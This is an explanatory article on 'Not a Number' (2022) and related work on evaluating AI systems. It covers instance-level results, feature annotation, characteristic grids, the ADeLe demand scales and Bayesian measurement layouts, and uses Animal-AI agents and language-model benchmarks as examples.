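# "Not a Number": evaluating AI systems by instance features and capability profiles

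## The 2022 paper and the problem with average scores

*Not a Number* (2022) is a paper on evaluating artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Ryan Burnell, John Burden, Danaja Rutar, Konstantinos Voudouris, Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo published it in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Researchers usually test an AI system on a large collection of problems and report a single number, such as the percentage it solved. *Not a Number* proposes recording properties of every problem, such as how far away a target is, and describing the system by how its success changes with those properties. The paper's ten-step procedure starts from a table of individual results and leads to predictions for new problems.

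All six authors worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also belonged to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hernández-Orallo was also a member of VRAIN, the AI research institute of the Universitat Politècnica de València. Cheke is a psychologist, and much of the paper's reasoning is based on how psychologists test people and animals.

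*Not a Number* is one stage in a longer programme. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo argued for a common approach to evaluating natural and artificial intelligence. He then co-organised the 2019 competition that later supplied the data for the 2022 paper. Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and other colleagues also proposed a metric of how general a natural or artificial intelligence is. After 2022 the programme moved on to measurement layouts, statistical models that link the features of a task to a system's capabilities, and then to ADeLe, a set of scales for rating what a test question demands of a language model. Burnell had joined the Alan Turing Institute in London by July 2023 and later led an evaluation framework at Google DeepMind.

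### Performance and capability

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, formally defines the programme's terms. A task, such as finding a way through a maze, consists of many instances. An instance is one test item, here a single maze, completely specified by a list of parameters (width, height, the position of the walls). When a system π attempts an instance μ, the evaluator records a response R(π, μ), for example 1 if the system reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. The same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so Burden defines performance as the expected response, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. With pass-or-fail scoring, this is the probability that the system succeeds on the instance.

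A test also has a distribution p, which fixes how often each kind of instance turns up. An aggregate score averages performance over that distribution:

A(π) = Σ p(μ) · ψ(π, μ), summed over the instances μ.

Of the two quantities in the sum, only ψ depends on the system. The tester chooses p, or it results from how somebody happened to collect the data.

A capability, by contrast, is a property of the system alone. It is the level of difficulty that the system can handle, where difficulty means how much an instance demands of that capability. Burden's example is a "size" capability for maze solvers, which is the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. Adding small mazes to the test does not change this capability. But evaluators cannot observe a capability directly. They have to infer it from performance on many instances, which requires understanding what makes an instance hard.

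Researchers often blur the distinction between capability and performance. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, has "capabilities" in its full title. Hernández-Orallo, one of its several hundred co-authors, says on his web page that the benchmark measures only performance.

### Two examples against averages

In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues describe two self-driving cars with similar success rates over many trips. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The same score, such as 62.5% of journeys made safely, could describe both cars. Yet an operator could keep the first car off winding roads on foggy days and trust it the rest of the time, but would have no such rule for the second. The second car's crashes might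 seem random only because the evaluator didn't record a feature that predicts them, such as road surface.

In the other example, an agent that has to navigate to a reward succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The tester then adds 1,000 trivial trials in which the reward lies directly in front of the agent. If the agent passes all of them, its score rises from 50% to about 95% (1,050 of 1,100), even though it navigates no better than before. In the formula above, ψ stays the same for every instance, but p shifts towards the easy ones.

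Real systems show the same effect. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same program would have scored far higher on a test set of only light-skinned faces.

Reporting a separate score for each category of task, as many benchmarks do, is only a partial remedy. Burnell and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that each category score is still an average, so it depends on which instances fall into the category. Categories are also poorly suited to continuous quantities such as distance. More varied test sets do not solve the problem either if the results are still combined into one number, because that number depends on the new mix of instances.

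Average scores are still useful in some ways. Burden grants that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50% on it. And if the test instances come from the same distribution as those the system will handle in use, the average is a fair estimate of how often it will succeed there. The argument against averages is strong when the two distributions differ, as they commonly do, and when somebody needs to know how the system performs on a particular kind of instance, such as a winding road in fog.

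### Characteristic curves and item response theory

The alternative is to plot a system's success rate against difficulty, which gives the system's characteristic curve. Ideally the curve begins near 1 for the easiest instances, stays high for a while and then falls towards zero, or towards the rate that guessing would give. The point where it falls marks the system's capability, which Burnell and colleagues measure by the area under the curve. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has an area of 5, and their illustration shows three agents with capabilities of 4.9, 5.1 and 6.5 on a scale that runs to 10. The thousand trivial trials would only make the curve more precise at its easy end. The area alone loses some information, because a system whose success drops sharply at 5 can have the same area as one whose success declines gently around 5. The curve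 shows that difference, which matters for the same reason as with the two cars.

Curves of this kind come from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and in particular from item response theory. In a common version of that theory, the probability that system i solves item j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the system, b the difficulty of the item and a its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Statisticians estimate all of these numbers together from a table of results, with many systems in the rows and many items in the columns. An item is difficult, on this approach, if systems tend to fail it.

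Burnell and colleagues keep the curve but reject this way of finding the difficulty. They call it "bottom-up" because the dimensions and the numbers both come from a population of test-takers. They want to work "top-down", from task properties expected on theoretical grounds to be challenging, such as fog for a driver. These properties can help explain why an item is hard, which a b of 1.7 does not. An evaluator can also measure fog before any car has driven through it, whereas a new item's difficulty can't be estimated until systems have attempted it or somebody has built a further model to predict it.

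Bottom-up difficulty can also depend on which models were tested. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, analyzes two multiple-choice benchmarks with a simpler relative of item response theory, in which an item's difficulty is the average score that models obtain on it. Its analysis used 66 older models for MMLU and 72 newer ones for its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The two sets of difficulties are not comparable because each is relative to its own sample of models. However, in a check on MMLU-Pro with 122 models, the estimates stayed fairly stable when the mix of models changed.

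The same position paper also contains a good argument for the bottom-up side. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, asks for simple deductions about which animal is afraid of which. Grouping 1,000 of its items by which models passed them produced three clusters that differed in their correct answers, with "wolf" in one, "sheep" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. Models seemed to succeed partly because they favoured certain animals. A researcher listing the features of deduction from theory would probably have thought of the number of steps or animals, but could easily have missed the effect of which animal was the answer.

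### Step 1: finding item-level results

Either approach needs the result for each instance, so the first of the ten steps is to choose a domain, task or benchmark for which the evaluator has these results or can get them. A leaderboard percentage is not enough, because nobody can tell from a score of 62.5% which journeys failed. If the results already exist, this step takes little work, since an evaluator can reanalyse an old competition without rerunning any systems.

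Often they are not available. In April 2023 five of the six authors, with eleven others, used the article in *Science* that reported the face-classification example to ask for a change of practice. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues set out four guidelines:

- report performance broken down by features that could affect it, and explain any decision to aggregate;
- design benchmarks to vary those features systematically, and annotate the instances;
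- publish every recorded result for each system on each instance;
- publish the information about each instance, including labels and annotated features.

They cited a 2018 analysis (Gundersen and Kjensmo) which found that only 4% of papers in leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. That figure predates the spread of large language models. The causes they named included the unrewarded work of cleaning and maintaining the files, and researchers' fear that others would find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up results first. They suggested that conferences and funders require researchers to release results instance by instance, and that each set of results carry an identifier so that others can cite it. To show that this was feasible, they pointed to HELM, a broad benchmark of language models whose makers had already done so.

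Three years later the practice was still uncommon, although the infrastructure had improved much. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes example-level data as rare in current reporting. Its shared repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but files with individual results are an optional addition to the aggregate records. The position paper on item-level releases comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. For AI agents, which take many actions in a row, the equivalent of an item-level result is a log of the whole attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should release such logs by default, which they do not yet do.

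*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible sources had released item-level outputs for the tasks its claim covered, though three had released them for other tasks. Sixteen sources on one topic cannot represent all AI research, but item-level data would settle these claims, since two models with equal averages may fail on different questions. More basic information is also missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of the published results they examined lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the test.

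The main objection to release is contamination. Once test items are public, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the test loses its value. Supporters of release propose embargoes, held-back items and access for vetted evaluators. The method in *Not a Number* could work without full publication, because each instance's features and the system's score are enough to draw a curve. But outsiders would need to see the items themselves to add features that the original testers had not thought of.

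A file of results can contain errors. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different examples in the two runs, so no comparison was possible. On another, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the local run produced real answers and low but non-zero scores. Anyone building a profile from the official file would have mistaken a technical fault for a lack of ability.

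### The Animal-AI data

For their own first step, Burnell and colleagues chose the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019, because it had results for many agents on each individual task. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the setting. The agent is a sphere in a small fenced arena with simulated physics. It sees through a single camera, senses its own speed, and can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. Coloured spheres stand in for food. Experimenters can use walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes to rebuild classic studies of animal cognition, such as radial maze tests of spatial memory in rats.

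Entrants received the arena and the inventory of objects and could train their agents however they liked. The organisers kept the test secret until the competition was over. It had 300 tasks in three variants each, 900 instances in all, ranging from fetching a visible reward to using tools. The platform has since grown. In a later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) count over 12,000 further tasks on object permanence alone, the understanding that a hidden object still exists.

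*Not a Number* uses a small part of this material. It covers 68 agents, most of them trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The tasks are 99 of the simplest in the test, in which the agent has to reach a reward in an arena with no obstacles. This gives at most 6,732 pass-or-fail results.

"Not a Number" uses such simple tasks because the agents did poorly on the harder ones. When almost every agent fails almost every time, the success rate is near zero whatever the features of the instance, so there is no pattern to explain. Fetching a reward was also easy to define, and it comes first in the order of skills. Beyret and colleagues note that researchers running animal experiments assume certain basic functions, or demonstrate them beforehand, so that they can attribute failure to the skill under study. An agent that cannot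 reliably cross an empty floor to a reward in plain view will also fail a test of object permanence, whether or not it can keep track of hidden objects.

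## Choosing and annotating the features of test items

A table of results shows which instances a system failed, but not why. Steps 2 to 4 of the procedure in *Not a Number* add information that might explain the failures. In step 2, the evaluator lists features that are easy to extract or annotate for every instance. The evaluator then sorts them into relevant and irrelevant features in step 3, and checks how each one relates to success in step 4. The features don't have to be in the raw data. For example, Burnell and colleagues suggest that a detector could determine the level of fog from images. Ideally, the evaluator can record the same features once the system is in use, because predictions about new instances depend on them.

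### Relevant and irrelevant features

A relevant feature should change the difficulty of the task, as fog does for a driver. Evaluators choose these features from theory and earlier research, and use them to find out how demanding an instance the system can handle. An irrelevant feature, such as the colour of an obstacle that a car has to avoid, should make no difference. Evaluators record irrelevant features to test robustness. If a car hits more grey obstacles than red ones, it has a weakness that a study of fog and bends would miss. A property that is irrelevant in one task can be relevant in another, as colour is when the object is a traffic light.

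For the 99 Animal-AI tasks, Burnell and colleagues chose three relevant features (the size of the reward, its distance, and whether it is in front of the agent or behind it) and two irrelevant ones (whether it is to the left or right, and whether it is green or yellow). They coded these by hand from the original competition information and standardized size and distance to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because smaller rewards are harder to find, they also reversed size so that a higher value means a harder instance for all three relevant features.

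Step 4 used Spearman correlations, which measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. A negative value here means agents succeeded less often as the feature increased.

| Feature | Expected to matter? | A higher value means | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Yes | Farther away | −0.20 |
| Front or behind | Yes | Behind the agent | −0.19 |
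| Reward size | Yes | Smaller | −0.13 |
| Colour | No | (no harder end) | −0.08 |
| Left or right | No | (no harder end) | 0.02 |

### Problems with the Animal-AI features

The correlations for the three relevant features all have the expected sign, but they are weak. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation for distance is also −0.20, so distance accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success. Some weakness is unavoidable, because the data combine 68 agents of very different skill, and no property of an arena can explain those differences. But size does not correlate with success much more strongly than colour, which was supposed to have no effect. Colour may have some effect, because a green reward ends the attempt in Animal-AI, so agents may have learned to treat it differently.

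Burnell and colleagues kept features with low correlations because in theory they should affect performance. This is reasonable at this stage, since a pooled correlation can hide a real effect. But it means that step 4 cannot remove a feature that somebody wrongly believes affects performance. The evaluator applies a stricter test later by checking whether the feature improves predictions.

A second problem is that distance and "behind" are correlated (0.66). Rewards behind the agent tended to be farther away, so when agents failed to reach them, the cause could have been the distance, the need to turn around, or both. Separating the two effects would require more arenas with a reward close behind the agent or far in front of it. Size and distance are almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so their effects are easier to separate.

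Most rewards in the test were between 20 and 35 units away, and none were between 5 and 10 or between 45 and 50, so the data contain no direct evidence about those two ranges. The concentration of rewards at middle distances may also have weakened the correlation.

The side a reward is on can matter for one agent even though its correlation across all agents is practically zero (0.02). Sparklemotion coped fairly well with rewards on one side and poorly with rewards on the other, while another agent, y.yang, managed both. An evaluator who dropped the feature because of the overall correlation would have missed Sparklemotion's bias, so features that seem irrelevant need checking agent by agent.

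### Estimating difficulty from other systems' results

With item response theory, evaluators don't have to choose or annotate features, and other systems' results can reveal unforeseen effects, such as the favoured animals in bAbI. But items can have the same difficulty number for different reasons. A small reward nearby and a large one far away could be rated equally difficult, although an agent with poor vision and an agent that moves badly would fail on different ones.

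Researchers can also look for several dimensions at once with factor analysis, which groups tests on which the same systems tend to do well. Studies of language models disagree on how many dimensions there are. In 2023, one study led by Burnell found three capabilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another, by David Ilić, found a single general one. A similar analysis by the research group Epoch AI later found two. The ADeLe Team, in a post arguing for its own method, attributes the disagreement to changes in the models and to narrow sets of benchmarks. Factor analysis cannot detect a capability that nearly every model has or nearly every model lacks, because the models hardly differ in it. Models may have differed little in logical reasoning, for example, until developers began training them to reason step by step.

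The team has a stake in the argument, but the statistical point is sound. It matters most for tracking progress over several years. Someone choosing between today's models loses little by ignoring a capability on which they are all equal.

### Annotation by a language model

Hand-coding five features for 99 simple arenas is manageable, but Burnell and colleagues list the work of annotating larger benchmarks as a limitation of their method. ADeLe, presented in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), removes most of that work. It has 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences, and two cover other things that make a question harder. Each rubric describes levels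 from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example questions per level.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied every rubric to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Human raters in the same project usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 instances on one rubric. At that pace, one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all the ratings.

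One of the paper's examples is a logic puzzle that asks what follows about A and E if every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. They suggest this test might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

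To make a 4 on one scale comparable to a 4 on another, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to solve an item at level l. Almost everyone would solve an item at level 1, and one person in 1,000 would solve one at level 4. The scales therefore don't depend on which AI systems exist, but they do depend on a human population, and the researchers have not yet calibrated them on real test-takers. The Sally–Anne test fits the rule badly, since psychologists use it with young children and most adults pass it easily. Until the scales are calibrated, it is safer to read the levels as ordered steps than as exact quantities.

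### Checking the ratings

Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 instances, 50 for each rubric, with three people rating each instance. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the r_WG index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random rating would produce:

r_WG = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random ratings).

An r_WG of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The humans averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 to 0.91 across the rubrics. On a six-level scale, 0.83 corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.7 of a level. The raters then discussed every instance on which they differed by two levels or more and settled smaller differences by majority vote. The r_WG between this consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues report averages of 0.83 for another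 large model, DeepSeek-V3, and 0.74 for the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the method does not depend on GPT-4o.

These figures support using a language model, but they have limits. The raters were members of the research team, and outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently. Agreement is also easy when an instance plainly doesn't involve a capability and everyone gives it a 0. Nor does agreement guarantee that a rating predicts failure. The humans and GPT-4o both gave level 5 for applied-science knowledge to a question about treating back pain in a woman with a history of breast cancer, but GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either both ratings were wrong or something outside their dimensions affected the result.

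Features also overlap in ADeLe, where the demand for abstraction (forming new concepts and generalising from examples) correlates above 0.8 with the demands for metacognition and for logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues keep two dimensions separate if they can imagine many tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other, even if current benchmarks contain few such tasks. Like Burnell and colleagues, they give theory priority over the correlations in the data.

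### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

Three of ADeLe's dimensions are "extraneous", meaning they affect success without being part of the capability or knowledge under test. They differ from irrelevant features, which should not affect success.

- Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books, on websites or in other tests. A model may solve a familiar question from memory, which makes it look more capable than it is.
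- Volume is the amount of work. Ten simple additions, scored as correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one, although none of them needs more mathematical skill. The 2025 preprint of the paper, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, ties the level to the logarithm of the time that a competent person would need.
- Unguessability is the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing. It runs from 0 to 100 and not from 0 to 5+, so a multiple-choice question with four options has a value of 75.

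Recording these dimensions lets an evaluator check whether a low score reflects weak reasoning or just long questions.

### What benchmarks measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the annotations to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended. They considered a benchmark sensitive to a dimension if its instances have an average level of at least 2 on that dimension and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of difficulties. They considered it specific if the average level is below 2 on every dimension that it does not claim to measure.

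None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Six were not sensitive to any dimension. The table shows the other 14, where "measured" means that the benchmark met the sensitivity criterion. The last column shows the dimensions both claimed and measured as a percentage of all dimensions in the row. These percentages match those the ADeLe Team published.

| Benchmark | Claimed and measured | Claimed, not measured | Measured, not claimed | Overlap |
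|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Applied and natural sciences | Formal and social sciences, metacognition | None | 40% |
| OmniMath | Abstraction, logical reasoning | Formal sciences, quantitative reasoning | Attention, identifying relevant information | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | Comprehension, formal sciences | Expression, natural sciences | Attention, identifying relevant information, quantitative and spatial reasoning | 25% |
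| MMLU-Pro | Applied sciences | Everyday knowledge; formal, natural and social sciences; quantitative and logical reasoning | None | 17% |
| Math | Logical reasoning | Abstraction, formal sciences, quantitative reasoning | Atypicality, knowing what one knows | 17% |
| Civil Service Exam | None | Logical reasoning | Applied and social sciences | 0% |
| Data Analysis | None | Abstraction, formal sciences, quantitative reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |
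| LSAT | None | Comprehension, abstraction, metacognition, logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge, social sciences | 0% |
| MedCalcBench | None | Formal and natural sciences, quantitative reasoning | Attention | 0% |
| Reasoning | None | Logical and spatial reasoning | Abstraction, identifying relevant information | 0% |
| SAT | None | Metacognition | Atypicality | 0% |
| MenatQA, TempReason and TimeQA (each) | None | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |

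MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but according to Zhou and colleagues, it mostly tests whether a model can find the right details in a patient's information.

The cut-offs of 2 and 1 are judgement calls, and a capability that is "not measured" may still be needed. A benchmark whose questions all require the same high level of logical reasoning would fail the sensitivity criterion because that level does not vary. In a benchmark that covers many subjects, such as MMLU-Pro, the average for one science can fall below 2 even if the questions on that science are hard. However, the table shows how little a single score on most of these benchmarks can reveal about the capability in question.

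The same kind of analysis can explain puzzling scores. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning but more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences, so the lower score doesn't show that the model reasons worse about science.

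### When more is not simply harder

All of these demand scales assume that more of a capability never lowers a system's performance. That assumption fails for propensities, which are tendencies such as caution or a preference for one colour. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. An overly cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

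They therefore replace the single demand level with an interval from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. If θ is the system's propensity, its chance of success is

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here a sets how steeply the chance of success falls at the limits of the interval, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. At each limit, the chance of success is about one half. If there is no upper limit, the last factor is 1 and the formula becomes the usual curve for a capability.

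The interval can also be used to measure how much a supposedly irrelevant feature matters. Suppose a system prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics from −3 to +3 for four propensities: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 used them to annotate the intervals. For each propensity, the researchers built a set of about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that mistakes would reflect tendencies more than a lack of ability. They then gave 12 language models instructions that pushed them towards each of the seven levels. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured level had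 a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level, but for extraversion only 4 of the 12 models reached that value.

They also tested whether propensities help to predict success on six existing benchmarks that were not designed with propensities in mind. They compared predictions from ADeLe's 18 demands alone with predictions that also used three of the propensities, leaving out colour. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance level). On benchmarks that the predictor had not seen in training, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.0068). On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.38).

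## Turning results into a capability profile

Once features are recorded for every instance, an evaluator can describe a system by where it succeeds and fails. In step 5 of Burnell and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator selects a few features, preferably ones that aren't strongly correlated, and plots success against them, both for all systems together and for each system separately. In step 7, the evaluator uses these plots, and any predictive models from step 6, to judge each system's capabilities. In step 8, the evaluator identifies areas where a system is competent enough to justify harder tests.

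### Conformance

If a feature makes a task harder, the success rate should fall as the feature increases. Burnell and colleagues call their measure of how closely a curve follows this pattern conformance. They group the feature's values into bins, calculate the success rate in each bin, and compute the Spearman correlation between those rates and a steadily falling sequence. Conformance is 1 if the success rate drops from each bin to the next, and −1 if it rises every time.

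For the 68 Animal-AI agents together, conformance is 1.00 for whether the reward is in front or behind, 0.80 for its size, 0.60 for its distance and −0.50 for whether it is on the left or right. The first three features, which are the relevant ones, therefore behave roughly as expected. The negative value for left or right matters little, because neither side should be harder.

Distance has the lowest conformance of the three relevant features, yet Burnell and colleagues write that its curve comes closest to the ideal fall from success to failure. Both may be right, since conformance ignores how far a curve falls. Success rates of 52%, 51% and 50% would give a perfect conformance of 1, even though such a feature hardly separates easy instances from hard ones. High values are also easier to get by chance when there are few bins. With three positions (in front, beside and behind), success rates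 in random order would have a one in six chance of a perfect score.

### Reading a characteristic grid

A curve for one feature can mislead when features are correlated, as distance and "behind" are in these data. The agent characteristic grid shows two features at once, with one on each axis, divided into bins. The colour of each cell shows the success rate, and its opacity and a printed number show how many instances it contains. Burnell and colleagues mainly plot distance against size, which are almost uncorrelated. Large, close rewards are in one corner and small, distant ones are in the opposite corner.

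Ironbar, one of the best agents, succeeds nearly everywhere on its grid. y.yang's success with large rewards declines gradually as they get farther away, but its success with small rewards has no clear relationship with distance. Juohmaru does well when rewards are large and close, and worse as they get smaller and farther away. Sparklemotion's successes and failures show little pattern. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may be a better choice than Sparklemotion because its limits are predictable.

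Step 8 calls Juohmaru's good corner an area of competence, and it determines which harder skills are worth testing. An agent that can't reach a reward also fails tests of object permanence, so a tester could give Juohmaru large rewards at short distances. Its failures would then be better evidence about object permanence. Sparklemotion has no clear area of competence, so a harder test would reveal little about it.

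### The capability number

Burnell and colleagues also derive a single capability number from a grid. It is the mean success rate over all cells that contain at least one instance:

C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K,

where K is the number of filled cells and s_k is the success rate in cell k. A cell with a hundred instances counts no more than a cell with one.

Suppose an agent's success rate is 1.0 for large rewards nearby, 0.8 for small rewards nearby, 0.6 for large rewards far away and 0.0 for small rewards far away.

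| Invented test | Success rate | Capability number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instances in each of the four cells | 60% | 0.60 |
| 70 near, large rewards and ten in each other cell | 84% | 0.60 |
| Ten in each cell, but the two far cells merged into one | 60% | 0.70 |
| Ten in each cell, but none with far, small rewards | 80% | 0.80 |

Adding sixty easy instances raises the success rate by 24 points but doesn't change the capability number, which is the intended advantage. But merging two cells raises the capability number to 0.70, although neither the agent nor the results have changed. Leaving out the hardest cell raises it to 0.80. In an aggregate score, the tester chooses p, the weight of each kind of instance. The capability number counts every filled cell equally, so these weights now depend partly on the choice of bins. Burnell and colleagues require sufficient coverage, but they later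 call the grids and capability metrics independent of the distribution of test instances. That is true only if the bins are fixed, every cell has enough instances, and the mix within each cell stays similar.

On the real data, the capability number has a correlation of 0.96 with the success rate across the 68 agents, so an evaluator who only wanted to rank the agents in this competition would have gained little from it. Burnell and colleagues expected the high correlation, and they expect the two measures to diverge more if the mix of instances changes. They also acknowledge that combining all the dimensions into one number loses information, so the grid is the more useful result.

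A grid shows only two features. Rain might impair a self-driving car only when there is also fog and heavy traffic, and even a full set of two-feature grids might not reveal this. Adding a third feature can leave too few instances in each cell. With 99 instances per agent, a five-by-five grid has about four instances per cell, but a third feature with five bins would create 125 cells, more than there are instances.

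### Measurement layouts

A year later, the same six researchers replaced the grid with a statistical model in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023). The paper starts from the problem that one failure can have several causes. Suppose an agent has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls and fails. It may not understand that a hidden reward still exists (object permanence), it may have forgotten which wall to go to, or it may be unable to get around the wall. If the agent does well on other tasks that need difficult navigation or a good memory, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely explanation. The researchers call this reasoning "triangulation".

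A measurement layout carries out such reasoning with probabilities. It is a network of quantities in which arrows show what depends on what, and a formula called a linking function defines each dependence. Researchers write the network by hand from what they know about the task. Its inputs are the features of the instance and the system's cognitive profile, which contains capabilities, biases (such as a tendency to turn right) and a noise level for results that nothing else in the model explains.

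For Animal-AI, the layout has two capabilities, navigation N and vision V. In slightly simplified notation, its formulas are

P(navigate) = σ(N − d(1 + h/2) + r·x)

P(see) = σ(V − s)

P(success) = (1 − n) · P(navigate) · P(see) + n · c.

Here σ is the logistic function, d is the distance to the reward, and s is the reward's size, reversed so that small rewards have high values. The variable h is 0 if the reward is in front, 0.5 if it is to the side and 1 if it is behind. The variable r is the agent's left–right bias, x is the side the reward is on (−1, 0 or 1), n is the noise level, and c is a constant equal to one minus the average success rate.

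Each capability has the same unit as the demand it has to meet. An agent with a navigation capability of 2.5 and no bias has an even chance of navigating to a reward 2.5 units in front of it. If the reward is the same distance behind the agent, it counts as 3.75 units away in the formula, and the chance drops to about 22%. Burden and colleagues set this penalty by hand, so the model does not estimate from the data how much of the difficulty comes from turning round and how much from distance.

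The layout multiplies the chances of success at navigation and vision because the agent needs both. If its chance of navigating is 0.9 and its chance of seeing the reward is 0.1, the product is 0.09, whereas an average would give a misleading 0.5. Psychometricians call such capabilities non-compensatory. Adding them would make sense if one could replace the other, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Because the chances are multiplied, an agent whose capabilities exactly match both demands has a one-half chance on each but, without noise, succeeds at the whole task only a quarter of the time.

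Burden and colleagues infer an agent's profile from its results. They start by treating every capability level on the scale as equally likely. A program then draws 2,000 sets of values for the capabilities, bias and noise, favouring those that make the agent's successes and failures probable. The mean of the draws is the estimate, and their standard deviation shows how uncertain it is. Unlike item response theory, the method needs no results from other agents.

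They applied it to the 68 agents on 69 of the simple tasks. The table shows four of the profiles.

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation (scale 0–5.3) | Vision (scale 0–1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 |
| Sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |

Juohmaru is much better at navigation than Sparklemotion, but their vision estimates overlap so much that either could have better vision. Their success rates on these 69 tasks differ by 18 percentage points, which weakens a 2022 example in which Burnell and colleagues presented them as having similar success rates but different patterns. AirbrainNM and daydayup are a better example because they have almost the same success rate but seem to have opposite strengths. Their uncertainties are still large, as expected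 from 69 pass-or-fail results.

The model fits some agents poorly. In y.yang's grid, failures lie along a diagonal, which no combination of the two capabilities would produce, so the model treats part of the pattern as noise. The published formula also cannot match the success rates of the best agents. The vision scale ends at 1.9, so P(see) never exceeds about 0.87, even for the largest reward. Ironbar, however, solved 99% of the tasks.

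### A blind test with synthetic agents

Nobody knows the true capabilities of the competition's agents, so their profiles can't be checked directly. Burden and colleagues therefore invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on 2,188 object-permanence and control tasks. One team designed the agents, and another wrote a layout with seven capabilities and tried to recover the profiles without knowing the designs.

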